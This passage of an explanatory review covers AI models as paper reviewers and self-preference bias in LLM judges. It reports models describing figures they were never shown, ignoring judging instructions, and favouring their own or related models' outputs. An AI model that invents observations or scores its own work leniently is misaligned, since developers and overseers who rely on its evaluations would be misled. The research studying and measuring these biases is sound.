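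The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, the two open models that gave nearly the same scores to rejected and accepted papers. They found 12.1% of the 145 planted errors. Both models were well over a year old by then, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, but there was a clear pattern in which errors they caught.

The models did best on invalid statistics. For example, Alharbi added "p = 0.08" to a claim that a method significantly outperforms its rival, although the conventional threshold for significance is p below 0.05. Working from text alone, Pixtral caught 67% of these errors and Qwen 28%. For altered numbers like the speed-up, the rates dropped to 36% and 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy gets worse with depth in a paper whose tables show it improving. A reader can spot the bad p-value within one sentence,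 but has to compare distant parts of the paper to notice an altered number or a reversed trend.

When Alharbi supplied the figures along with the text, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%, and both models gave higher scores. When the models had no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway, despite instructions to mark that part of the form as not assessable. A detailed comment on a figure is therefore poor evidence that a model looked at one.

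Pixtral had also proposed the errors, which may partly explain why it found more of them than Qwen did. A more general limit of the method is that planted errors tend to be contradictions, because these are easy to insert and verify. Many faults in real papers are omissions or poor choices, such as a missing control or an unsuitable method, which a reviewer can't find by comparing one figure with another.

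### The AAAI-26 pilot

The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference tested their reviewing system on a wider range of faults. The system ran on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. It cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

Biswas and colleagues tested whether reviewing each paper in stages helps. They built a set of planted faults called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. They took 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before and had GPT-5.4 edit the source files to introduce 783 faults, each in its own copy of a paper. A fault in the evaluations might be a missing baseline or a misread result. They then compared the full staged system with a single prompt that asked for the whole review at once. The table shows the share of planted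 faults that each found, and the share found by the one stage meant for that kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Planted | Single prompt | Matching stage | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

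The full system found about 500 of the faults, compared with about 336 for the single prompt, but it still missed more than a third.

Some of the missed faults may not have been worth mentioning. Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted faults and agreed that 22 deserved a mention in a review. They agreed that nine were too minor and disagreed about the other four. Both thought six of the seven correctness faults deserved a mention, but only three of the seven presentation faults and three of the seven significance faults. A reviewer that sensibly left out a trivial change to the wording would still lose a point in this test. SPECS also doesn't penalize false alarms, which favors systems that list more criticisms.

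The organisers' survey suggests that the model found more real faults than human reviewers did but also raised more false or trivial ones, although the survey records opinions and not verified faults. Authors, reviewers and chairs sent in 5,834 responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. The model's reviews had the higher average on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). Human reviews did better on the other three. Respondents thought that the model's reviews focused more on minor issues (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and gave more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

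The survey results need caution because respondents knew which review came from the model and chose whether to answer. Authors also supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of the model's reviews. Since authors saw a bigger difference between the two than reviewers and chairs did, the overall gaps partly reflect who rated which kind of review.

Reviewers and chairs saw the model as a complement to human reviewers. About 47% agreed that its review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that the model judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

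Biswas and colleagues found no invented references, a familiar fault of earlier models, among 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews. They checked the citations with a detection tool and then inspected the doubtful ones by hand. The only error they found was a paper listed under the wrong venue.

### Experts who checked each criticism

Precision is harder to measure than recall, because someone who knows the field has to check every criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

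A scientist first decided whether the criticism was correct, meaning that the paper really had the problem. If it was, the scientist rated the problem's significance. If the problem was at least marginally significant, the scientist then considered whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same versions of the papers that the journals' reviewers had seen. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, which let one model, reviewing a chemistry method, do checks that few human reviewers have time for. It noticed that the authors' program passed a matrix to a standard solver without any safeguard, quoted the solver's documentation on when it fails, and reported that it had reproduced the failure.

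GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models scored about the same as that reviewer. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the reviewer did, but made up for it with correct criticisms that were more often significant and well supported.

The comparison somewhat favoured the models because Kim and colleagues told them to list at most five criticisms. The models averaged 4.2 per review, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 and included many small requests. Human reviewers limited to their five strongest points would probably have scored higher.

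About a quarter of the models' criticisms (26%) matched nothing that a human reviewer had raised. One model's review covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, roughly the same as a second human's review did (25.8%). But two models shared 21.0% of their points, while two humans shared only 3.1%, so a second reviewing model adds much less than a second person.

Kim and colleagues traced most of the incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses. The models did not know a subfield's accepted methods well enough, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, and treated minor issues as serious ones. The third weakness matches the complaint in the AAAI survey. It also suggests another way a reviewer can be harsh without scrutinising the paper, which is to present a real but trivial problem as grounds for rejection.

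### A comparison with well-paid reviewers

Journal reviewers usually work unpaid and in a hurry, so a model may outperform them without being very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares models with stronger reviewers. It uses 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their review, 88% rated its quality high or very high.

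Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for the task and searched the web about twelve times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared Claude's review with the human one.

The model's reviews won on every criterion that King and Worthington measured. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders of presentation. When GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, Claude's review won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons.

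A result this lopsided could come from the judge's taste, since language models may prefer text that other models wrote. King and Worthington took several precautions:

- They chose a judge from a different company than the reviewer.
- They had the judge decide which topics mattered for each paper before it saw either review, so that it could not pick topics to suit the one it liked.
- They rewrote the human reviews in the model's style and repeated the comparison, to separate a liking for the wording from a liking for the content.
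- They checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, since a fluent review can be generic or wrong.
- They asked three former editors of leading journals to judge ten pairs each without knowing which review was which.

The editors also preferred the model's reviews in a large majority of cases. Their 30 judgments are the best protection against a bias that all language models share, but each editor judged only ten pairs, and an experienced editor may recognise a model's prose without a label.

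King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the model's advice ended up with better papers, or what would happen to a field if all its journals switched to model-written reviews. Comparing two reviews also cannot reveal faults that neither mentions. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help the author revise, not to decide whether a journal should accept the paper, so the model may give better advice than a paid expert and still be bad at making that decision.

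The low rate of incorrect claims seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in their study, which may explain the difference. The standard used to check the criticisms may also matter. A specialist can reject a criticism that fits the manuscript but ignores how the field works, and many of the criticisms that Kim and colleagues' scientists marked as incorrect were of that kind.

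King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, which had opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know who had written each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results may be right, because an editor can find a review clearer or more useful even if it covers fewer points.

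### Proposals with no results to check

Models are far worse at judging research proposals than finished papers, which give a reviewer much more to verify, such as tables and proofs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models in August 2026 on plans for research in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. A model is right when it prefers the proposal that researcher scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference about 77%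 of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Most of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. But the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is too wide to be explained by that uncertainty alone.

These results show that models disagree with researchers, but not necessarily that they miss faults. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals and kept the most confident answers. They spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

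Still, the models were clearly at fault for one error. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question, because a neat answer can still be poor research, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on how well each proposal fitted it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Deleting the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

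Fable 5's results suggest how much this habit lowered its accuracy. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the same-question pairs, well below chance, so it seems to have consistently preferred the wrong feature.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, but more reasoning did not reliably help the other models. Examples of researchers' past preferences also had mixed effects. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the models often used the examples as a shortcut, checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

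### What separates the good results from the bad

A stronger model probably finds more faults, but few tests isolate the model's effect. GPT-5 found 43% of the SPECS faults with a single prompt, whereas Qwen and Pixtral found 12% of Alharbi's. The two tests used different errors and papers, so the gap does not measure the difference between the models. Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating it by giving three models the same tools and instructions, and only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human reviewer. Later models still have much room for improvement. On the automated version of the test that Kim and colleagues released for evaluating them, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 score of 50.5% and GPT-5.4 had 41.4%.

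The instructions also affect how many faults models find, and the evidence here is cleaner because researchers changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. Alharbi added an instruction to compare the numbers in the abstract with those in the results and to check claims about figures against the images. The detection rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. The instruction did not point to any particular error, so the models had already been capable of finding the additional errors but had not looked for them, which is a lack of diligence in the ordinary sense. We cannot tell from this test whether they missed the remaining 78% for the same reason or because they lacked the ability to find them.

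The AAAI system extended this idea by giving each kind of fault its own stage. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit in *Beyond Imitation* from a system that works through a manuscript in detail before it writes a review. The system had a high detection rate for logical contradictions inserted into conference papers, which they credit to both the underlying model and the system's design.

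Tools helped less than one might expect. In the AAAI system, the correctness stage could run Python code but improved on the single prompt by only 8 points, which could be due to chance. The story stage had no tools and improved on it by 31 points. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the paid reviewers in the matched condition, where it had no tools. The format in which a model receives the paper may matter more. In early trials, Biswas and colleagues found that GPT-5 misread equations and tables in PDF files, so they added a plain-text copy of each paper. Some survey respondents still complained of such misreadings.

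The kind of fault has the most consistent effect on whether models find it. Models do best when the paper contains the evidence against a claim, especially in the same sentence as the claim. They do worse when they must know what a field expects, and worst when they must judge how much something matters. In SPECS, faults of correctness were detected most often and faults of significance least often, with both the single prompt and the full system. Better instructions can help a model notice that a contribution is slight, but the model must also judge the point worth reporting. The stage that looked for faults of significance found 82 of the 154 that Biswas and colleagues had planted, and only 69 of those remained in the final reviews.

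## Self-preference, or favouring output like one's own

Self-preference is a language model judge's tendency to favour its own output, or its model family's, more than quality explains. Some researchers call it self-enhancement bias, a term that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) credits to the 2023 paper on MT-Bench. Companies often have a model judge its own answers. A developer may use its model as the judge when ranking that model against rivals, or let a model score its own attempts during training.

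Self-preference is the extent to which a model favours its own answers more than their quality warrants. Picking its own answer is not a fault in itself. If a model solves nine problems in ten and its rival solves four, a fair judge will usually pick the first model's answer, even when that model is the judge.

Self-preference resembles capture more than any other fault of reviewing models does, because the reviewer and the party under review are related. But a judge that favours its own answer may recognise the answer as its own, favour the style, or repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the answer. The last is an ordinary error that would occur even if the judge had no tie to the author.

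### Own scores, others' scores and a gold judgment

The simplest measure of self-preference is the mean score a judge gives its own answers minus the mean score it gives other models' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, object that this mixes bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers will show a gap even if it judges fairly. Their DBG score is instead the judge's score for its own answers minus a gold score for the same answers, which is an independent estimate of what they deserve.

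Suppose that a judge and an independent panel both score two sets of answers out of 10.

| | Judge's mean score | Gold score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Rival's answers | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The simple measure gives 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0. The DBG score is only 8.0 − 7.2 = 0.8, because the panel also rated the judge's answers above its rival's. This still overstates the self-preference, since the judge is lenient and scores the rival half a point too high as well. Subtracting that half point leaves 0.3 points of self-preference.

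The correction is only as reliable as the gold judgment. For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the gold judgment. If all language models favour a certain kind of answer, so will the panel, and the DBG score will not reflect that preference.

### Recognition and familiar text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 distinguished its own text from text by humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, and self-preference rose and fell with that ability. Swapping the source labels on the texts also reversed the preference for some models and datasets, so at least some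 judges followed the label more than the text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered another explanation in the same year, which does not require a judge to recognise anything. They linked self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a particular model. A language model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of N tokens,

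perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of ½, the perplexity is 2. If every token had a probability of ¼, it is 4. A model's own text nearly always has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens to which it gave high probabilities. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, summarise what Wataoka and colleagues found: GPT-4 showed significant self-preference, and judges in general rated low-perplexity text more highly than human evaluators did.

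If a judge favours its own output because it recognises the text, it should favour only text that it takes for its own. If the cause is familiarity, it should also favour other text that it finds easy to predict, such as the output of a related model.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found evidence of the second pattern in four families of open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from its own family. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's family and −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. They caution that this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a clear and correct answer may be both easier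 to predict and better.

### Mathematics and code with checkable answers

When tasks have right answers, researchers can distinguish deserved favour from bias without a panel's opinion. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs. The judges did not see which model had written each answer, and they judged every pair in both orders.

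Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. They also favoured their own answers more, but usually when those answers were correct. In the mathematics pairs where exactly one answer was right, the largest Qwen model's votes for itself were correct 96.6% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B's were correct 95.2% of the time. On facts and code, both models' figures were between 81% and 89%.

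The stronger judges did worse on pairs in which their own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of such pairs in mathematics and 73% in factual questions. Such pairs are rare for a strong model, so more than 95% of its votes for itself could still be right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express this as an equation. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is the better one, w the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and b the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is better. Then

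bias = (1 − a) · w − a · (1 − b).

The first term is the share of all pairs in which the judge wrongly votes for itself, and the second is the share in which it wrongly votes against itself. Take a judge with a = 0.90, b = 0.95 and w = 0.80. It votes for itself in 93.5% of pairs when it deserves to win 90%, so its bias is only 3.5 points. It looks almost fair, even though it votes for itself in four out of five pairs where its answer is worse. Researchers testing whether a judge is biased therefore now look mainly at w.

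### Judges that cannot answer the question

Roytburg and colleagues argue that a high w does not prove self-preference either. A judge that got a problem wrong is probably a poor judge of that problem, whoever wrote the answers. If it cannot tell the right solution from the wrong one, it may choose the wrong one half the time, and on these problems the wrong one is always its own.

To test this, they take a question that the judge answered badly and a rival answered well. They then find a third model whose answer also fell short of the rival's, and show the judge that answer in place of its own. The difference between the two votes is

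Δ = s(own worse answer against the rival's) − s(third model's worse answer against the rival's),

where s is the probability that the judge gives to the worse answer. Suppose that a judge gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance of being better, and gives the third model's wrong answer 45%. Earlier studies would have reported 50% as harmful self-preference. With the new baseline, only 5 points remain.

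Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way on 37,448 queries. As published at ICML in 2026, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reports that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The lay summary on the conference website describes this figure as a share of reported instances, but the body of the paper uses it as a share of the amount of preference. The paper's usage makes more sense, because the lay summary's would be hard to reconcile with half of the findings remaining significant.

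The averages hide large differences between models, as a few of the results show.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over a third model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | 10.3 |
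| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

These rates are average vote probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with the final verdicts that Chen, Wei and colleagues counted. The small Llama model shows no bias toward itself in mathematics or factual questions, while the larger models still show a clear one. But the mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 problems, because the model seldom loses to its rivals.

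The last row weakens the original claim the most, because Panickssery and colleagues also used news summaries. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgment.

The baseline has its own weakness, because two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways. If a judge wrongly works out that the solution is 12, it will tend to prefer 12 no matter who wrote it. Comparing how much it favours its own 12 and another model's 15 would make a repeated mistake look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only third-model answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and again using only third models with similar overall accuracy. Both versions gave consistent results, though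 with more uncertainty.

The baseline could also subtract too much. If a third model comes from the judge's own family, its text will be familiar to the judge, so any preference for familiar text would raise both votes and cancel out. A small excess is therefore better evidence against a preference for the judge's own output specifically than against a preference for text like it.

### Tests on models from late 2025 and 2026

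Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all eight recent models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For every answer, they took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. The quality of the answer cancels out because every model ranks the same text.

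On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The table shows four of the eight judges. The judges' ranks for their own answers follow from the win rates in the paper, and the other judges' ranks follow from the differences in rank.

| Judge | Mean rank from other judges | Mean rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
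| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 seems to favour its own answers less than the GPT models favour theirs, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could have raised them by only about one place.

Poor judgment cannot explain the larger differences. A judge that ranked the answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. Random errors might therefore raise the rank of Qwen 3.8 27B's weak answers a little, but they would not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's to 1.7, and they would lower Claude Opus 5's.

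These results could also arise because the same opinion shapes both a model's answers and its judgements. A model that favours a certain drug will recommend it when writing an answer and reward answers that recommend it when judging. The seven other models may disagree in both roles. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own advice or the other judges underrated it.

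The judges' self-preference does not seem to come from seeing their own names on answers. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Among the older models that Panickssery and colleagues tested, however, swapping the labels sometimes reversed the preference.

The same test shows that raw scores can misleadingly suggest modesty. In scores out of 5, GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Both results would make sense if it graded all the answers strictly.

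Other recent tests found less self-preference, or the opposite. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of about equally good answers to everyday requests. A pair counted as equal if the answers' average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of 10. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer when neither was its own.

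Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three showed no meaningful bias either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for an arbitrary one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42% for an arbitrary one. These figures depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged equal. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers answers with a quality that those two models don't value and its own answers lack, it will seem biased against itself.

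Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, studied how four models respond to corrections of their own writing. A model writes a draft that breaks an instruction, such as a length limit, and a program confirms both the fault and a proposed repair. The model then accepts or rejects the repair. Guey and Bougault found little or no self-preference. This suggests that a model can give up its own text when the fault is plain, but many faults in essays, medical advice or research papers are harder to see.

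### Self-preference under detailed rubrics

Developers who want stricter judgments often replace an overall score with a rubric of yes-or-no questions, which seems to leave less room for favouritism. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve judges on criteria that a program can verify. The judges had to decide whether a response followed an instruction, such as writing without commas, or whether code would pass a particular test.

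One measure of self-preference uses only criteria that an answer has failed. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers on these criteria by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. General leniency raises both rates, so it does not by itself raise the ratio.

On programming problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, and dividing by a small rate easily produces a large ratio. GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, the ratio for GPT-5 fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

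Roytburg and colleagues' objection applies here too. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it may well misread it again as a judge. Comparing code of similar difficulty does not rule this out, because the other models may have failed for different reasons.

Pombal and colleagues came closer to an answer with a test on medical conversations. They looked at criteria that, according to a panel of five models, both GPT-5 and a rival had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.3 times as often as those of GPT-oss-120B, and 1.5 times as often as those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These ratios are far below 20, but they could still affect a ranking. Across the whole medical test, GPT-5 favoured itself by about 4 points out of 100, after allowing for its general strictness.

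Self-preference also varied with the type of criterion. It was stronger on subjective topics, such as communication and when to send a patient to emergency care, than on whether the answer followed instructions. It was also stronger on negative criteria, which take points away when an answer has a particular fault. To apply these to its own work, a judge has to find something wrong with it.

A model can favour its own output on one task and not on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own code but not its own medical answers, where its ratio was 0.93, and it was strongly biased against its own responses in Yang and colleagues' test on everyday requests. The two Llama 4 models favoured their own code but marked their own medical answers harshly. A single figure for a model's self-preference therefore means little unless the task is specified.

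Pombal and colleagues also tested the two explanations from 2024, familiarity and recognition, on the nine open models among their judges. If familiarity explained self-preference, the bias should disappear when a judge compares its own text with other text that is equally predictable to it. On code, the bias remained, with a ratio of 1.48 for the most predictable quarter of the answers. The results fit recognition better, as the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for code that it did not.

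This result does not prove that recognition comes first. A judge may call an answer its own because it already rates the answer highly, much as Claude Opus 4.6 said it recognised new papers it could not have seen. The training experiments by Panickssery and colleagues are better evidence for a causal link because they changed recognition directly, but the models they used are now several generations old.

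### Related models and preference leakage

A judge can also favour other models in its family, but a naive comparison is misleading about which families are biased. Awuni and colleagues first compared how much each judge supported its own family with how much it supported other families. By this measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none. But Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so the measure mostly reflected the quality of the answers.

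Awuni and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. In both cases, support was 7.6 points higher when the judge came from the same model family as the answers. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The effect remained after they accounted for the preferences of human readers who didn't know who had written the answers.

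*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge can favour a model trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote, even if the trained model has a different family name from the judge. Suppose a company trains a smaller model, B, on thousands of sample answers written by model A, then asks A to compare B with model C, which learned from people's writing. B has picked up A's habits, so A's preference for text like its own benefits B, although A wrote none of the answers in the comparison.

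Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for a judge's bias towards models trained on data written by the judge or a related model. They distinguish three cases: the judge is the same model that wrote the training data, one of the two models inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. An outsider cannot easily detect any of these, because the model being judged may have a different name and come from a different company than the judge, and its developer may not have published where the training data came from.

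Preference leakage also makes self-preference hard to describe as capture. Model A gains nothing from model B's success and has no information that the two are related. It favours B because B's text resembles its own. This can still help the same companies that a captured judge would help, since a widely used model would tend to favour every model that learned from it.

### Disguising the author

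If recognition drives self-preference, hiding the author should reduce it. Ansari and colleagues showed that nearly all of the effect was present when the judges saw no names, so hiding the author requires changing the style as well as removing names.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether disguising who wrote an answer reduces self-preference. Replacing a few words in each answer with synonyms did reduce it, but removing most of the differences in style between the two answers brought it back. One possible reason is that the content then stands out more. Even without the judge's usual phrasing, its own answer still contains its conclusion, which it may favour for the same reasons as before.

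Roytburg and colleagues repeated this setup with their baseline, using questions about long reading passages. Before the baseline correction, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout gave their own wrong answers 30% to 35% of the vote. After it, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to vote for their own wrong answer than for another model's, and only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own, by 6.5 points. Two of the three judges therefore had no self-preference that a disguise could remove. Rewording that lowered their votes for wrong answers may have worked by making the comparison easier.

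### Changing how the judge works

Asking a judge to reason before it votes has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But with Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference tended to rise in the Qwen models.

Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest a possible reason. In Pombal and colleagues' test on following instructions, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to about 1.6. Reasoning may have removed more of its errors about other models' answers than about its own, leaving a larger share of its remaining leniency for its own answers. Both ratios have wide uncertainty, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

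Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won most of the five comparisons. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in the models that had shown a lot of it. A list of criteria does not help much on its own. Ansari and colleagues gave their judges five criteria but let them rank the answers by overall judgment, and self-preference was about the same as without criteria (1.22 positions with them, 1.26 without). The benefit may come from making the judge commit to a separate choice on each criterion.

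The judging format can also increase self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' test, open models favoured themselves much more when comparing two answers directly than when scoring one answer or checking it against a rubric. One possible reason is that a direct comparison sets the judge's own answer against a competitor's.

### Judges from other families and panels

An obvious remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the candidates, as King and Worthington did. This removes direct self-preference, but because of preference leakage, a judge from a different company may still not be independent. It also does not remove preferences that most language models share, which could lead them to favour machine-written text, including research papers, whichever model wrote it.

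Pooling judges from several families is more practical when the candidates include most of the leading models. Pombal and colleagues had the largest judge from each of five families vote on every criterion. On code, the ratio for GPT-5's answers fell from 20 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On instructions, where most judges already had little self-preference, the panel made no clear difference.

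Some self-preference remained because the judges made many of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues checked this on criteria that every model's answer had failed, where any vote to pass is an error. The five judges agreed more often than expected by chance, so they must have passed some of the same failed answers. Jain and colleagues' panel of fourteen judges also shared mistakes.

A panel of judges also needs to be balanced. In Awuni and colleagues' test, a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Those older judges were very sensitive to the order of the answers, so some of these differences may not come from favouring the same family.

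A strongly biased judge can affect the ranking even on a balanced panel, as Ansari and colleagues' results show. Across all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with a mean rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 4.39. Excluding each model's verdicts on its own answers would change these to about 4.7 and 4.5, putting Claude Sonnet 5 ahead. GPT-5.6 Terra would still be judging its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 would still be judging Claude Sonnet 5, so a stricter organiser would exclude those verdicts too.

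## Whether model-assisted reviewers favour model-assisted papers

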